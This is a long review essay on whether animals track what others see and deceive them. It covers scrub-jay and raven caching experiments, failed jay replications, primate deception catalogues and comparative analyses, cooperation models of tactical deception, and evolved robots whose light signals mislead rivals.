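*Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'* (Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk, 2012) summarises a 2006 experiment in which Dally, Emery and Clayton tested whether it matters to jays who watches them hide food. Nine jays hid worms in front of a dominant bird, in front of a subordinate bird or in private. Each time they had one tray near the neighbouring cage and one farther away. When another bird was watching, they preferred the far tray. Once alone again, they moved a larger share of their worms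 if the onlooker had been dominant, and they seemed to take them mainly from the near tray, although there were too few birds to test this. The jays also seemed to take account of which onlooker had seen which hiding place. An onlooker threatens only the food it saw a jay hide, so a jay that moved food after any encounter with another bird would often waste its effort.

### Behaviour rules and stress

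In 2007, Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli argued that experiments of this kind cannot show that an animal represents what another sees. A jay has to work out that a rival saw the food from something observable, such as which way the rival was facing. A rule could connect any such cue directly to the response, for example "if another jay faced the tray while I filled it, move the food." The rule predicts the same behaviour without any representation of seeing. Sceptics call this the "logical problem", according to *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016). The scrub-jays were alone when they moved their worms, but they had seen the onlooker earlier, and a memory of its gaze would have been enough to trigger such a rule.

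Michael Tomasello and Josep Call answered that almost every new result requires another rule, which the animal must have learned in some past situation that nobody observed. Van der Vaart and colleagues take this argument seriously. Some of the rules would also be hard to learn. To learn that food hidden near an onlooker should be moved later, a jay would have to remember how far each hiding place was from each onlooker and relate those distances to later thefts. In a small aviary, distance probably has little effect on whether food is stolen.

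Van der Vaart and colleagues tried to explain the results without theory of mind or a long list of rules. They simulated a bird that remembers every place where it has hidden or recovered food, though these memories fade over time and contain random errors. Onlookers, especially dominant ones, raise the bird's stress, as do searches that find nothing. Stress makes the bird hide more food, including food it has already hidden.

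The simulated bird therefore starts moving worms while the onlooker is still there, and afterwards it remembers many places that no longer contain any. Hours later, alone, it searches some of those places and finds nothing. Its stress level rises, and it moves the worms it does find. It never remembers that another bird was watching, yet it moves more food after being with an onlooker, as the real jays did.

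The model also reproduced the effects of dominance and distance with only one learned rule, a preference for hiding food far from other birds. This preference leaves fewer worms in the near tray, so searches there fail more often and the bird moves a larger share of what remains.

Van der Vaart and colleagues set three adjustable numbers in the model so that the simulated birds matched the real ones, which makes the match weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. They also made four predictions. Jays that move more food during recovery should already have moved more during the hiding session. During recovery, they should begin moving food only after several failed searches. They should take proportionally more from emptier trays. Any source of stress should have the same effect, whether or not it is social.

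The model needed further assumptions to explain two of the jay results. Van der Vaart and colleagues suggest that only birds that have stolen find a neighbour stressful, because only they have learned that trays can move from one cage to another. They also suggest that jays respond to who saw what because meeting the same onlooker again revives the stress felt earlier. Both ideas are plausible, but each reduces the model's advantage in simplicity.

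Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested the last prediction with eight jays. Each jay hid up to 20 peanuts in a tray, which the experimenters then emptied out of its sight. When the jay got the tray back, it also received 40 more peanuts. In the comparison condition, the jay had never had any food to hide in the tray it got back. The jays lost about 14 peanuts on average, but they did not hide more of the new ones in response. They did put a smaller share in the tray that the experimenters had emptied. A limitation of the test is that it measured how much new food the jays hid, not how much old food they moved. Thom and Clayton defend it by arguing that the stress model attributes both behaviors to the same drive.

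Their other experiment is harder to reconcile with the stress model. The same jays hid peanut halves in a single tray in two sessions, one with an onlooker and one in private, and marks on the nuts showed which session each came from. Later, when alone, the jays took out a larger share of the nuts the onlooker had seen them hide than of those they had hidden in private. Under the stress model, a failed search should make a bird move whatever is nearby, so the jays should have treated neighbouring nuts alike. The statistical evidence is modest, with a p-value of 0.031 in a one-sided test, or about 0.06 in a two-sided one. If the result is sound, jays respond to the circumstances in which they hid each item, though a rule about remembered gaze would still explain that.

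### The raven and the peephole

A bird can hear that a rival is near without being able to see where it is looking. Sound can also reveal where food is hidden. Veit, Browning and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, describe an experiment in which Eurasian jays found more of another bird's food if they had heard the bird hiding it. They searched more in noisy gravel than in quiet sand after hearing the other bird hide food in the gravel. A jay therefore has a reason to hide food quietly when a rival can hear it, and researchers have reported that jays do so even when the rival cannot see them.

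Bugnyar and colleagues used sound to test ravens that could not see a rival or remember one looking at them in similar circumstances. They tested ten hand-raised ravens in Austria, using two adjoining rooms. The wall between the rooms had two windows with wooden covers, and each cover had a 2 cm wide peephole that the experimenters could open or close. The ravens knew the windows but had no experience of the peepholes.

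The experimenters first recorded how each raven hid pieces of cheese and dog food with another raven next door. The windows were either open or covered, and the peepholes were closed. At the end of each trial, the experimenters opened the large window and then let the birds from next door in to look for the food, so there was a real risk of theft. When the windows were open, the ravens finished hiding each item faster and returned less often to improve their hiding places than when they were covered. This precaution makes sense because ravens are strongly attracted to objects they see another raven touch, though they tend not to find food by following another bird's gaze.

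The ravens then learned to use a peephole to find food they could steal. A person in the next room called the raven's name and showed it a piece of cheese through the hole. While the raven watched, the person buried the cheese in the sand and then opened the door. To pass, the raven had to find the cheese within 30 seconds twice in a row on two consecutive days. One raven was afraid of the peepholes and dropped out, which left nine for the test.

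In the test, the experimenters covered the windows and opened one peephole, but this time the next room was empty. A hidden loudspeaker played the sounds of a familiar raven of the same sex as the raven being tested. The tested raven heard a call just before it received its food, wing-flapping about 30 seconds later, and another call during the second minute.

| Condition | Windows | Peepholes | Next room |
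|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | open | closed | live raven, visible and audible |
| Not observed | covered | closed | live raven, audible only |
| Peephole | covered | one open | empty, with recorded raven sounds |

All nine ravens hid their food faster in the peephole condition than when a live raven was behind closed covers and peepholes. As a group, they also returned less often to improve their hiding places. Bugnyar and colleagues found no significant difference between the peephole and observed conditions. But the difference in hiding time was close to significant (p = 0.08 after correcting for multiple comparisons), so the result doesn't show that the ravens treated the two conditions the same.

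The ravens could not have been responding to a rival's eyes or head, because no rival was present. They had also never seen another raven use a peephole, and had no chance to learn that food hidden near an open one gets stolen. Bugnyar and colleagues interpret the result using a proposal by the psychologist Andrew Whiten. An open window with a raven behind it looks very different from a small hole with sounds coming through the wall, and hiding food quickly is a different behaviour from leaving it alone afterwards. Each learned link between a situation and a behaviour would need its own history of learning. But if both situations produce a single internal state, something like "another raven can see this", a raven that learns what a peephole allows will change both behaviours at once.

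The comparison between an open and a closed peephole was imperfect because the sounds also differed. The ravens heard a live bird when the peepholes were closed and a recording when one was open. No trial combined the recording with closed peepholes or an open peephole with silence. Emery and Clayton also raise the concern that the ravens may just have become cautious in a strange situation. Bugnyar and colleagues reply that general caution would have made the ravens hide less food or stay away from it. The ravens still went back to look at their hiding places and held back only from touching them.

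Emery and Clayton also point out that the peepholes were low enough for a raven to look through and perhaps see that the room was empty. They object that the experimenters chose their two measures after seeing the data, and that more obvious forms of protection did not change. This criticism is only partly fair, since Bugnyar and colleagues chose the measures because they had differed between open and covered windows before the ravens learned about the peepholes. The peephole results therefore did not influence the choice. Emery and Clayton propose better controls, such as a peephole above the raven's line of sight, or two open peepholes with a perch beside only one of them.

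The ravens also didn't reliably use the part of the room that a bird at the peephole couldn't see. They placed an average of 2.78 items out of view and 1.78 in view, a difference that could be chance. They may have represented only that the rooms were open to each other when a rival was near, without working out what the rival could see. Bugnyar and colleagues suggest that the ravens may have a "minimal" theory of mind, which keeps track of which agents have encountered which objects without representing beliefs. They also note that nobody knows how well adult humans would do at the same task.

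The ability to use one's own experience with a barrier to infer what others can see may be uncommon. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others’ visual access* (2024) reports a negative result for dogs, even though they respond readily to where people look.

### Failed replications in Eurasian jays

Experiments on Eurasian jays had seemed to show that birds also respond when something blocks a visible rival's view. Legg and Clayton (2014) placed one tray behind the transparent arm of a T-shaped barrier and another behind its opaque arm. The jays put a larger share of their food behind the opaque arm when another jay was watching than when they were alone. Amodio, Farrar and colleagues tried to build on this finding but could not reproduce it (*Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, 2021).

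They wanted to combine it with a result from *Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies* (2017). A jay that has just eaten its fill of one food temporarily loses interest in it. In the 2017 experiment, jays preferred to hide the food that the onlooker had just eaten, which the onlooker would be less likely to steal. Amodio and colleagues think theory of mind is unlikely to explain this, because the preference also appeared when the jays had not seen what the onlooker ate. The jays must have picked up on the onlooker's behaviour while they were hiding food, which would be behaviour-reading.

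A jay that combined the two kinds of information would hide more food behind the opaque arm when the onlooker still wanted that food. The seven jays in the first experiment did not do this. The median share hidden behind the opaque arm was 17% when the onlooker wanted the food and 50% when it had just eaten the same food. In the second experiment, the jays had one tray, behind either a clear or an opaque screen, and a choice of two foods to hide. Their choice did not depend reliably on the screen or on what the onlooker had eaten.

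Amodio and colleagues then tried to repeat the original findings. In a short version of the T-barrier test, the median share behind the opaque arm was 71% with an onlooker and 54% without. In a full repetition, it was 50% with an onlooker and 44% without. Neither difference was statistically significant. The fifth experiment did not reproduce the effect of what the onlooker had eaten. They ran all of these tests in the laboratory that had produced the original results, with some of the same birds.

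These failures are not strong evidence that the jays lack the ability, because the experiments were too small to detect anything but a large and consistent effect. With seven birds and no ties, the two-sided test that Amodio and colleagues used in their first two experiments gives a significant result only if all seven birds change in the same direction, or if six do and the seventh bird's change is among the two smallest. Suppose a real effect gives each bird a 75% chance of changing in the predicted direction. At least six of the seven would then do so only about 44% of the time, so the test would miss the effect more than half the time. In the full repetition of the T-barrier test, the typical jay also hid fewer than two items per trial, which makes its preferences hard to measure.

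The same calculation casts doubt on the original successes, because those studies were of similar size. Small experiments reach significance mostly when chance exaggerates the effect, so if journals prefer positive results, the published record will overstate the effect. Amodio and colleagues know of another, unpublished failure to repeat the 2017 result. Zeiträg and Jacobs (2021), in *The elusive perspective of a food thief*, see the same weaknesses across research on animal cognition. No other laboratory kept Eurasian jays at the time, so nobody could check the results independently.

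The jays may also have changed since the earlier studies. They were about five years older, and no onlooker in these experiments had stolen their food in that time. Amodio and colleagues suggest that the jays may have learned that precautions were unnecessary. This would fit the success of the raven experiment, in which other ravens came in to search for the food after every trial. If so, the behaviour depends on continued experience of theft, and researchers who protect their birds' food may gradually remove the effect they are trying to study.

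A video experiment with scrub-jays is difficult to interpret for similar reasons. *Difficulties when using video playback to investigate social cognition in California scrub-jays* reports that nine jays hid food in front of a screen showing another jay, an empty cage or a swinging rope. Seeing the jay on the screen did not make them prefer a tray behind an opaque barrier. The data were about 3.6 times more likely if the video had no effect than if it had one. Perhaps the image, 6 to 8 cm tall, did not look like a real rival. But the experiment did not include a live onlooker, so the jays might not have responded to one either.

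### Chimpanzees and macaques

By 1997, researchers agreed that great apes could predict others' behaviour from cues but, according to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (2022), disagreed about whether apes understood the mental states behind it. In 2000, Hare, Call and Tomasello tested this by having a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food. Both could see one piece, but only the subordinate could see the other. *Vicarious representation* reports that the subordinate strongly preferred the piece that the dominant could not see. Researchers later adapted the experiment's design for artificial agents.

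In this experiment the rival was visible but could not see one of the pieces of food, so the subordinate could not choose between them just by noticing that the rival was there. Other researchers disputed the result, but an experiment with better controls later reproduced it. A rule about gaze could still explain it, because a subordinate might avoid any food that a dominant is facing with nothing in between.

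A 2001 version by the same researchers varied what the dominant had seen earlier. According to *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, a subordinate that had watched someone hide food was more likely to approach it if the dominant had not seen it being hidden. The dominant's current line of sight is not enough to explain this. But the subordinate could have remembered whether the dominant was facing the food when it was hidden, as the scrub-jays could have remembered their onlooker.

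More recent experiments removed gaze in another way. Bugnyar and colleagues describe a game in which chimpanzees took turns choosing food and could predict a competitor's choices without seeing it look at the options. This is good evidence against the simplest gaze rules, but it concerns what the competitor prefers or infers, not what it can see.

In 2008, Call and Tomasello concluded that chimpanzees have a theory of mind in the broad sense but probably do not understand false beliefs. When a subordinate takes food that a dominant has not seen, it benefits from the dominant's ignorance without having to create a false belief. The food-competition experiments therefore suggest that chimpanzees can take another's perspective and perhaps understand what others know, but they do not show chimpanzees deceiving others by planting false beliefs.

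Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues (2015), in *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour*, cite a 2006 study in which chimpanzees hid from a person who was competing with them for food. The researchers distinguish three forms of deception. In functional deception, an animal learns through reward that a certain action helps it avoid trouble. In the second form, it hides because it understands what its rival can see, which requires perspective-taking. In the most demanding form, it conceals both itself and its intention to hide. The researchers treat an indirect approach to a hiding place as a sign of this last form, provided that the animal takes the detour only when the rival is watching.

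Overduin-de Vries and colleagues looked for these forms in macaques that mate secretly. High-ranking males often interrupt other males' matings, so a pair benefits if the top-ranking male does not notice. The researchers watched two groups of rhesus macaques and two of long-tailed macaques, 74 adults in total, for 567 hours. They put up two screens at a time and usually moved them daily, so that the monkeys could not simply learn that one spot was safe. One group also had a screen with holes through which a hidden pair could watch the male.

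The monkeys hardly used the screens. Of 965 sexual interactions, 14 took place near one, six on the side hidden from the top-ranking male and eight on the side he could see. Instead, the monkeys moved away from him, and were about 5 m farther from him during sex than at other times. Distance makes a couple less noticeable, and in the wild it also puts more vegetation between them and the male. A monkey could learn from experience to move away, because matings far from the male are less likely to be interrupted. Overduin-de Vries and colleagues therefore classify the behaviour as the simplest form of deception.

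The result is surprising because long-tailed macaques had taken account of what a rival could see in an earlier experiment on food. Overduin-de Vries and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the difference, since mating openly carries about the same risk of attack as openly snatching food. Their figures support this for rhesus macaques, whose top-ranking males attacked about half of the couples they could see. Top-ranking long-tailed males attacked a quarter, compared with 52% for food, so weaker motivation could still explain the difference in that species. Hiding a mating also requires two animals to coordinate, and the monkeys may have ended up behind a screen by chance too rarely to learn that it helped.

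### Competition as a test and as a cause

These experiments use competition because it gives animals a reason to pay attention to what others can see, but they do not show that competition caused the ability to track what others see to evolve. Zeiträg and Jacobs compare hiding and stealing food to an arms race, which takes place over many generations, but each experiment tests animals from a single generation with a shared evolutionary history. Individual experience makes the link harder to establish. If scrub-jays do need to steal before they protect their own food, they may have evolved a general ability to learn from experience, which could have spread for reasons unrelated to theft. Van der Vaart and colleagues note that ravens also acquire some of their tactics gradually as they grow up.

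Cooperation is another possible cause. Male Eurasian jays feed their mates during courtship, and they tend to offer a food that the female has not just eaten. Amodio and colleagues point out that later studies reproduced this result with the same males, while the evidence from competition in the same species did not hold up. Feeding a partner well strengthens the pair's bond, so responding to what another bird wants could have been useful even without competition. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare lineages that compete to different degrees but cooperate to a similar degree.

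## Comparisons of deception and mind-reading across primate species

If competition selects for deception, species that compete more intensely should deceive more often than their close relatives. Nobody has directly measured how intensely members of a primate species compete to predict each other, so researchers have examined how deception and mind-reading vary with brain size, group size and forms of cooperation.

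Comparisons across species need to correct for shared ancestry. If chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas all have large brains and deceive often, they may have inherited both traits from one ancestor, so they may not be three separate pieces of evidence that the traits go together. The usual remedy is to compare differences between relatives, for example by checking whether the larger-brained of two sister species also deceives more. Repeating this at every fork in a family tree of 24 species gives 23 independent comparisons.

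A second correction is for observation effort. A species that many teams have watched for decades will produce more records of a rare behaviour than one that a single team watched for a season. Researchers therefore include a measure of research attention in the analysis, such as the number of papers on each species. This does not correct for what observers hoped to see. Whiten and Byrne (1988), in *Tactical deception in primates*, asked whether chimpanzees are really special or whether they attract scientists who are keen to find cleverness.

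### The catalogue of deception

Whiten and Byrne became interested in deception while studying baboons. One baboon that was being chased suddenly stared at the horizon, as baboons do when they spot a predator or a neighbouring group. Its pursuer stopped to look and never resumed the chase. They called this "tactical deception". An animal takes an act it normally performs honestly and, on rare occasions, uses it in a different context. There, a familiar individual is likely to misinterpret the act, to the actor's advantage. The definition excludes camouflage and fixed mimicry but covers functional as well as strategic deception.

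Any one researcher sees few cases of apparent deception by primates and hesitates to publish them. Whiten and Byrne sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists and received 75 records. They kept all of them, including some in which perhaps nobody was fooled. They sorted the records by function into concealing, distracting, creating a false image, manipulating a target through a third animal, and diverting a target towards an innocent victim.

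Some records are hard to explain without perspective-taking. Hans Kummer watched a female hamadryas baboon spend 20 minutes shifting about two metres, while seated, to a place behind a rock. There she groomed a young male, behaviour the group's leader often would not tolerate. The leader could see her back and the top of her head, but not her arms or the young male. A rule such as "move until I can't see him" would not explain the position she ended up in. But this happened once, and Kummer doubted that it was an accident mainly because she moved so slowly.

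Other records have simpler explanations. A female olive baboon groomed a male who was holding an antelope carcass until he lolled back, then snatched the meat and ran. She may have planned this, or she may have settled for grooming when she could not get the meat and then taken it when she had the chance. Whiten and Byrne suggest checking whether such grooming is done in a way that would help get the meat, for example by concentrating under the chin, where it would make the male lean back.

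Byrne and Whiten (1992), in *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, used the expanded catalogue of deception records to compare species, adjusting for how much researchers had studied each one. Baboons and especially chimpanzees had more records than expected, while lemurs and their relatives had none. Records suggesting that the deceiver attributed intentions to others came mainly from great apes. Signs of visual perspective-taking were more widespread among monkeys and apes.

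Byrne and Corp then tested whether deception is linked to the size of the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain that supports much of perception, planning and learning, in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004). Their sample covered 18 species from all the major branches of the primate tree, according to National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys*. After controlling for how much each species had been observed, they found more records of deception in species with a larger neocortex. Neither the size of the rest of the brain nor group size had a significant effect.

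Byrne and Corp took this as support for the idea that social challenges drove the growth of the neocortex, but they explained the link through learning. Deception depends on learning quickly and knowing a lot about one's companions, and a small neocortex may limit both. A large-brained species could therefore deceive more because it is better at learning tricks that work, even if it has no theory of mind. They used deception as a stand-in for general social skill, which has no simple measure, and Byrne expected that measuring cooperative skill would have given a similar result.

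### How cooperation can favour deception

McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, propose that cooperation itself creates the opportunity for deceit. In their model, animals meet in pairs over many rounds. In each round an animal can help its partner, which gives the partner a benefit b and costs the helper c, or it can refuse. Each animal inherits one of three strategies:

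- A conditional cooperator tries to help only partners that cooperate.
- An honest defector never helps and does nothing to hide it.
- A tactical deceiver never helps but tries to hide the fact, at a cost d.

Cooperators make mistakes and help honest defectors in a proportion s of their interactions. They also fail to recognise a deceiver with probability q, so they help deceivers in a proportion q + s − qs. The subtraction avoids counting an interaction twice when both errors occur. If C, D and H are the shares of cooperators, deceivers and honest defectors in the population, the average payoffs per round are

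cooperator: (b − c)C − c(q + s − qs)D − csH

deceiver: b(q + s − qs)C − d

honest defector: bsC

Subtracting the last payoff from the one above it shows that a deceiver does better than an honest defector only if

bq(1 − s)C > d

The left side is zero if there are no cooperators. It is also zero if cooperators help everyone regardless of behaviour (s = 1), because a cheat then has no reason to hide. Deception pays in this model because some animals cooperate and are selective about whom they help.

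McNally and Jackson illustrate the model with b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2. Suppose also that d = 0.25. In a population of cooperators, each earns 1 per round. If deception works with probability 0.8, a rare deceiver receives help 84% of the time and earns 1.5 × 0.84 − 0.25 = 1.01, so deceivers spread. An honest defector would earn only 0.3. Once deceivers have replaced the cooperators, they have nobody to exploit and each loses 0.25 per round, so honest defectors, who earn zero, take over. If deception works only half the time, a rare deceiver earns 0.65, less than a cooperator, and deception cannot spread.

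It can last if cooperators get better at spotting deceivers as deceivers become more common, perhaps through learning. McNally and Jackson represent this by setting q = 1 − D. With the numbers above, the population settles at three quarters cooperators and one quarter deceivers. Both earn 0.65, while a rare honest defector would earn 0.225. If deception reduces a deceiver's payoff by less, deceivers become more common, and at d = 0.1 they make up half the population. But when they become too common, honest defectors can invade and cooperation collapses. Deceivers, like bluffers in Kuhn poker, depend on others being honest most of the time.

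This challenges the claim that competition selects for deception. The model still includes a conflict of interest, since a deceiver gains at a cooperator's expense, but the pressure to deceive comes from partners who check past behaviour. Deception is wasted effort in a population where everyone openly refuses to help. The model also does not specify how the deceiver hides its cheating, so it does not predict theory of mind.

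#### Do more cooperative species deceive more?

McNally and Jackson expected each additional form of cooperation to create another opportunity for deceit. To test this, they scored each species on cooperation, giving one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food, and caring for other animals' young. They took deception records from the 1990 version of Byrne and Whiten's catalogue and added later published cases. The data covered 24 species: 3 prosimians (the group that includes lemurs), 17 monkeys and 4 apes. The analysis corrected for shared ancestry and for the number of papers on each species between 1982 and 2012. It also included the neocortex ratio, which is the size of the neocortex divided by the size of the rest of the brain.

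The table gives the estimated effect of each predictor on the logarithm of the deception frequency plus one, with standard errors in brackets.

| Records used | Cooperation score | Neocortex ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Free-ranging animals only | 0.96 (0.34), p = 0.010 | 0.83 (0.63), p = 0.20 |
| Including captive animals | 0.72 (0.23), p = 0.005 | −0.04 (0.43), p = 0.93 |

If the logarithms are natural, an effect of 0.96 means that each extra form of cooperation multiplies one plus the deception frequency by about 2.6. Using neocortex volume instead of the ratio gave similar results. These results do not overturn Byrne and Corp's finding, because the neocortex estimates are imprecise. In free-ranging animals, the data are compatible with both a sizeable positive effect and no effect.

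The cooperation score is also a poor measure of what the model describes. Two monkeys that form a coalition usually do so against a third, so the score partly measures competition. The score also counts forms of cooperation without recording whether animals refuse to help known cheats. The records of deception do not match the model closely either. Many of Whiten and Byrne's examples involve an animal hiding a mating, keeping food to itself or escaping an attack, whereas the model is about hiding a failure to help. Since the analysis included no separate measure of competition, it cannot show that competition is unimportant. A better test would count only deception that occurs during cooperation. McNally and Jackson describe the comparison as initial support, because nearly all the records are anecdotes.

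Some evidence from fish suggests that reputation matters. Cleaner wrasse eat parasites off larger "client" fish but prefer to bite off the clients' nutritious mucus. Clients that see a cleaner bite tend to avoid it. Some cleaners stroke small clients with their fins, which attracts large ones, and then bite the large ones. In *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse*, Binning, Rey and colleagues (2017) injected cleaners with the hormone cortisol to simulate a high need for energy. The fish came from two reefs. On one, clients were plentiful and cleaners normally behaved better when watched. On the other, cleaners typically did not behave better when watched.

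After the injection, only cleaners from the busy reef stroked small clients more and bit large clients more often than small ones. Cleaners from the quiet reef cheated more, especially with small clients. We would expect this pattern if deception develops where reputation matters. However, the change on the busy reef came mainly from fewer bites to small clients, so large clients may have been no worse off. The two reefs could also differ in other ways.

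### A hiding game for seven species

Records of deception are indirect evidence of mind-reading. Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017), in *Reading wild minds*, tested mind-reading with a game of hide and seek. A familiar keeper hid a piece of fruit in the hand selected by a computer, and the animal could eat it if it chose that hand. The 39 animals were chimpanzees, gorillas, orangutans, two species of macaque, sooty mangabeys and ring-tailed lemurs.

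Each animal was meant to play 12 sessions of 60 trials, divided between three computer opponents. One hid the fruit in the same hand 65% of the time, whatever the animal did. The other two, the level-0 and level-1 learners from the 2014 mathematical model of recursion depth, hid it in the hand they predicted the animal would not choose.

On average the animals beat the first opponent and lost to the other two, both of which human adults had beaten in an earlier experiment. Species with larger brains did worse overall. To find out why, Devaine and colleagues fitted ten models of learning to the choices of 35 animals. Four used simple rules, such as repeating a choice that had just been rewarded. The other six accounted for how the opponent would respond to the player. They then calculated the probability that each animal was using one of those six. The average for each species ranged from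 0.25 in mangabeys to 0.81 in chimpanzees.

Across the seven species, this probability rose with brain volume (r = 0.75, p = 0.03) but not with group size (r = −0.22, p = 0.69). Devaine and colleagues conclude that general brain capacity limits theory of mind more than the demands of life in large groups do. The statistical support for this is weaker than the two correlations suggest. With seven species, a correlation of 0.75 gives p = 0.03 only in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives just over 0.05. A direct comparison of brain volume and group size as predictors gave p = 0.07. The group size result is also compatible with a true correlation as high as about 0.6.

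When Devaine and colleagues divided the species by brain size, the large-brained group consisted of only the three apes, so a single change in an ancestor of the apes could also explain much of the pattern. The correlation with brain volume remained significant after a correction for shared ancestry, but again only in a one-sided test (p = 0.04).

Unexpectedly, the apes' play best fitted a cooperative version of "influence learning", in which a player adjusts its prediction of the other's next move to allow for the effect of its own last move. They played as if the keeper wanted them to find the fruit. Repeating a choice makes sense with a helpful partner, who will learn to put the fruit there, but a competitive opponent can exploit it. This explains why the species with larger brains lost more often. It also makes the experiment hard to use as evidence that mind-reading evolved through competition,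 although the keepers fed these animals every day and were not natural rivals.

Devaine and colleagues call influence learning a precursor of theory of mind because its rule depends on whether the other player is a partner or a rival, though it does not represent what that player believes. They found no strong evidence that any of the seven species reasoned about nested beliefs, whereas most human adults in their earlier experiment were best described as level-2 learners.

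Results evidently depend on which test researchers use. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) tested 96 lemurs from six species and found that those from species with larger groups did better on a social task but not on a nonsocial one. Group size is a crude measure of competition, though, since members of a small group can fight more than members of a large one. In *The lemur baseline*, lemurs matched monkeys and outperformed apes on a set of theory-of-mind tasks, despite having much smaller brains.

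### Diet and the direction of cause

Brain size may have grown for reasons unrelated to social life. According to *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, the leading explanation in the 1980s was that primates needed larger brains to find fruit, which is scattered and available only at certain times. If searching for fruit selected for larger brains, and larger brains made tricks easier to learn, Byrne and Corp's correlation would appear even if selection had never favoured deception. Larger brains could also have come first and then allowed animals to maintain more relationships.

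Studies using different measurements have supported each of these explanations. *Comparative tests of primate cognition* (Deaner and colleagues, 2000) lists analyses linking brain size to fruit-eating, home range, group size and deception. Some used the whole brain and others only the neocortex, and they adjusted for body or brain size in different ways. These choices can change which explanation the data support. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) found that diet, but not sociality, predicted primate brain size.

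### Separating competition from cooperation

Researchers' choice of questions has also made competition look more important. In 2005, Louise Barrett and Peter Henzi complained that work on Machiavellian intelligence emphasised exploitation and deception at the expense of tolerance and coordination. Schmelz and Call (2016) note in *The psychology of primate cooperation and competition* that most experimental research on competition has concerned theory of mind and deception, while research on cooperation has mostly tested whether animals collaborate and help. If researchers rarely look for mind-reading in cooperation, its absence from the literature is weak evidence that animals do not use it there.

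Chimpanzees have done well on tests of mind-reading when competing for food and mostly badly when cooperating, but the competitive and cooperative experiments usually differed in other ways too. In *Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions for cooperators and competitors*, Grueneisen and colleagues (2017) used matched cooperative and competitive tasks, and the apes took account of what both partners and rivals could see.

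*Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (Schwob, Bettle and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. Rhesus macaques have steep hierarchies and fight fiercely, while Barbary macaques are more tolerant and form more coalitions. The two species are closely related and have similar brains, group sizes and social organisation. If competition drives mind-reading, rhesus macaques should be better at it.

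Schwob and colleagues tested 60 male rhesus and 40 male Barbary macaques living in semi-free-ranging groups. In one task, a person looked up or down, and the researchers recorded whether the monkey looked up too. In another, a person watched a piece of fruit move into a box and then reached into either that box or an empty one. A monkey that expects people to act on what they have seen should look longer at the reach into the empty box. A third task also used looking time to test whether monkeys expected a person to keep reaching for the same object after it had moved.

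The monkeys responded as predicted in all three tasks, and the size of the response did not differ reliably between the species. On a cruder measure, 35% of Barbary macaques and 12% of rhesus macaques "passed" all three. But passing required only a difference in the right direction, so a monkey looking around at random would have up to a one in eight chance of passing all three, and the rhesus macaques did no better than that.

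These results do not support the idea that fiercer competition produces better mind-reading, but the tasks involved neither competition nor cooperation and may have missed abilities that appear only when animals compete. Two species provide only one evolutionary comparison, so testing more monkeys of the same two species would not settle the question. Macaques include many species, ranging from despotic to tolerant, so researchers could repeat the test across several pairs of close relatives.

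## Evolved robots and game-playing agents without language

Researchers can run experiments with simulated robots and game-playing neural networks that they can't run with macaques, such as repeating their evolution or training under stronger competition. These agents start with random weights and have never seen human text, so if they mislead each other, the behaviour must come from their training, though in some cases a designer rewarded it directly.

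### Robots that hide their food

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved robots under four regimes that differed only in how the robots were related and how selection worked. Groups of ten simulated robots searched a three-metre-square arena containing a food source and a poison source. Both sources glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. A robot gained a point for each moment it spent at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light, which used no energy and was visible to other robots. Only eight robots could fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others to it risked being pushed away.

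Across the four regimes, group members were either clones or unrelated, and selection favoured either the best individuals or the best groups. The robots evolved useful signals when they were clones, when selection favoured the best groups, or both. They either lit up near the food and approached blue light, or lit up near the poison and mostly avoided blue light. These groups did better than control groups with disabled lights.

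Unrelated robots under individual selection tended to light up away from the food, and their groups did worse than the controls. In 17 of 20 runs, the robots were still attracted to blue light. The robots and the task were the same in every regime, so the conflict of interest must have caused the difference. This is more direct evidence than any comparison between primate species provides.

Floreano and colleagues call this signalling deceptive because light far from the food attracts rivals and reduces crowding at the food, which would make it functional deception. But the pattern could instead reflect concealment, if selection acted mainly against lighting up near the food and had less effect on lighting up elsewhere.

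Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied the competitive regime in more detail. They evolved 100 groups of 10 robots for 500 generations in each of 20 separate lines. Each robot had 33 genes, which set the strengths of the connections from 11 inputs to 3 outputs. Two outputs drove the tracks and the third controlled the light. In each generation, the best 20% of robots reproduced, and the researchers assigned the offspring to groups at random.

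In a first experiment, the robots' blue lights came on at random half the time. As the robots got better at finding food and staying there, more of the light came from around the food. The light became an accidental cue to where the food was, and the robots evolved to approach it. In a second experiment, how the robots used their lights could evolve too.

#### Measuring the information in the light

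To measure how much the light revealed, Mitri and colleagues divided each robot's view into four quadrants. At each time step until the robot reached the food, they ranked the quadrants from most to least blue light and noted which one contained the food. If p₁ is the share of time steps when the food was in the brightest quadrant, p₂ the share when it was in the second brightest, and so on, the uncertainty about the food's location is

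H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

Its maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39, when the food is equally likely to be in any of the quadrants. The information index is

I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4

An index of 0 means that the light reveals nothing, and 1 means that it reveals the food's quadrant every time.

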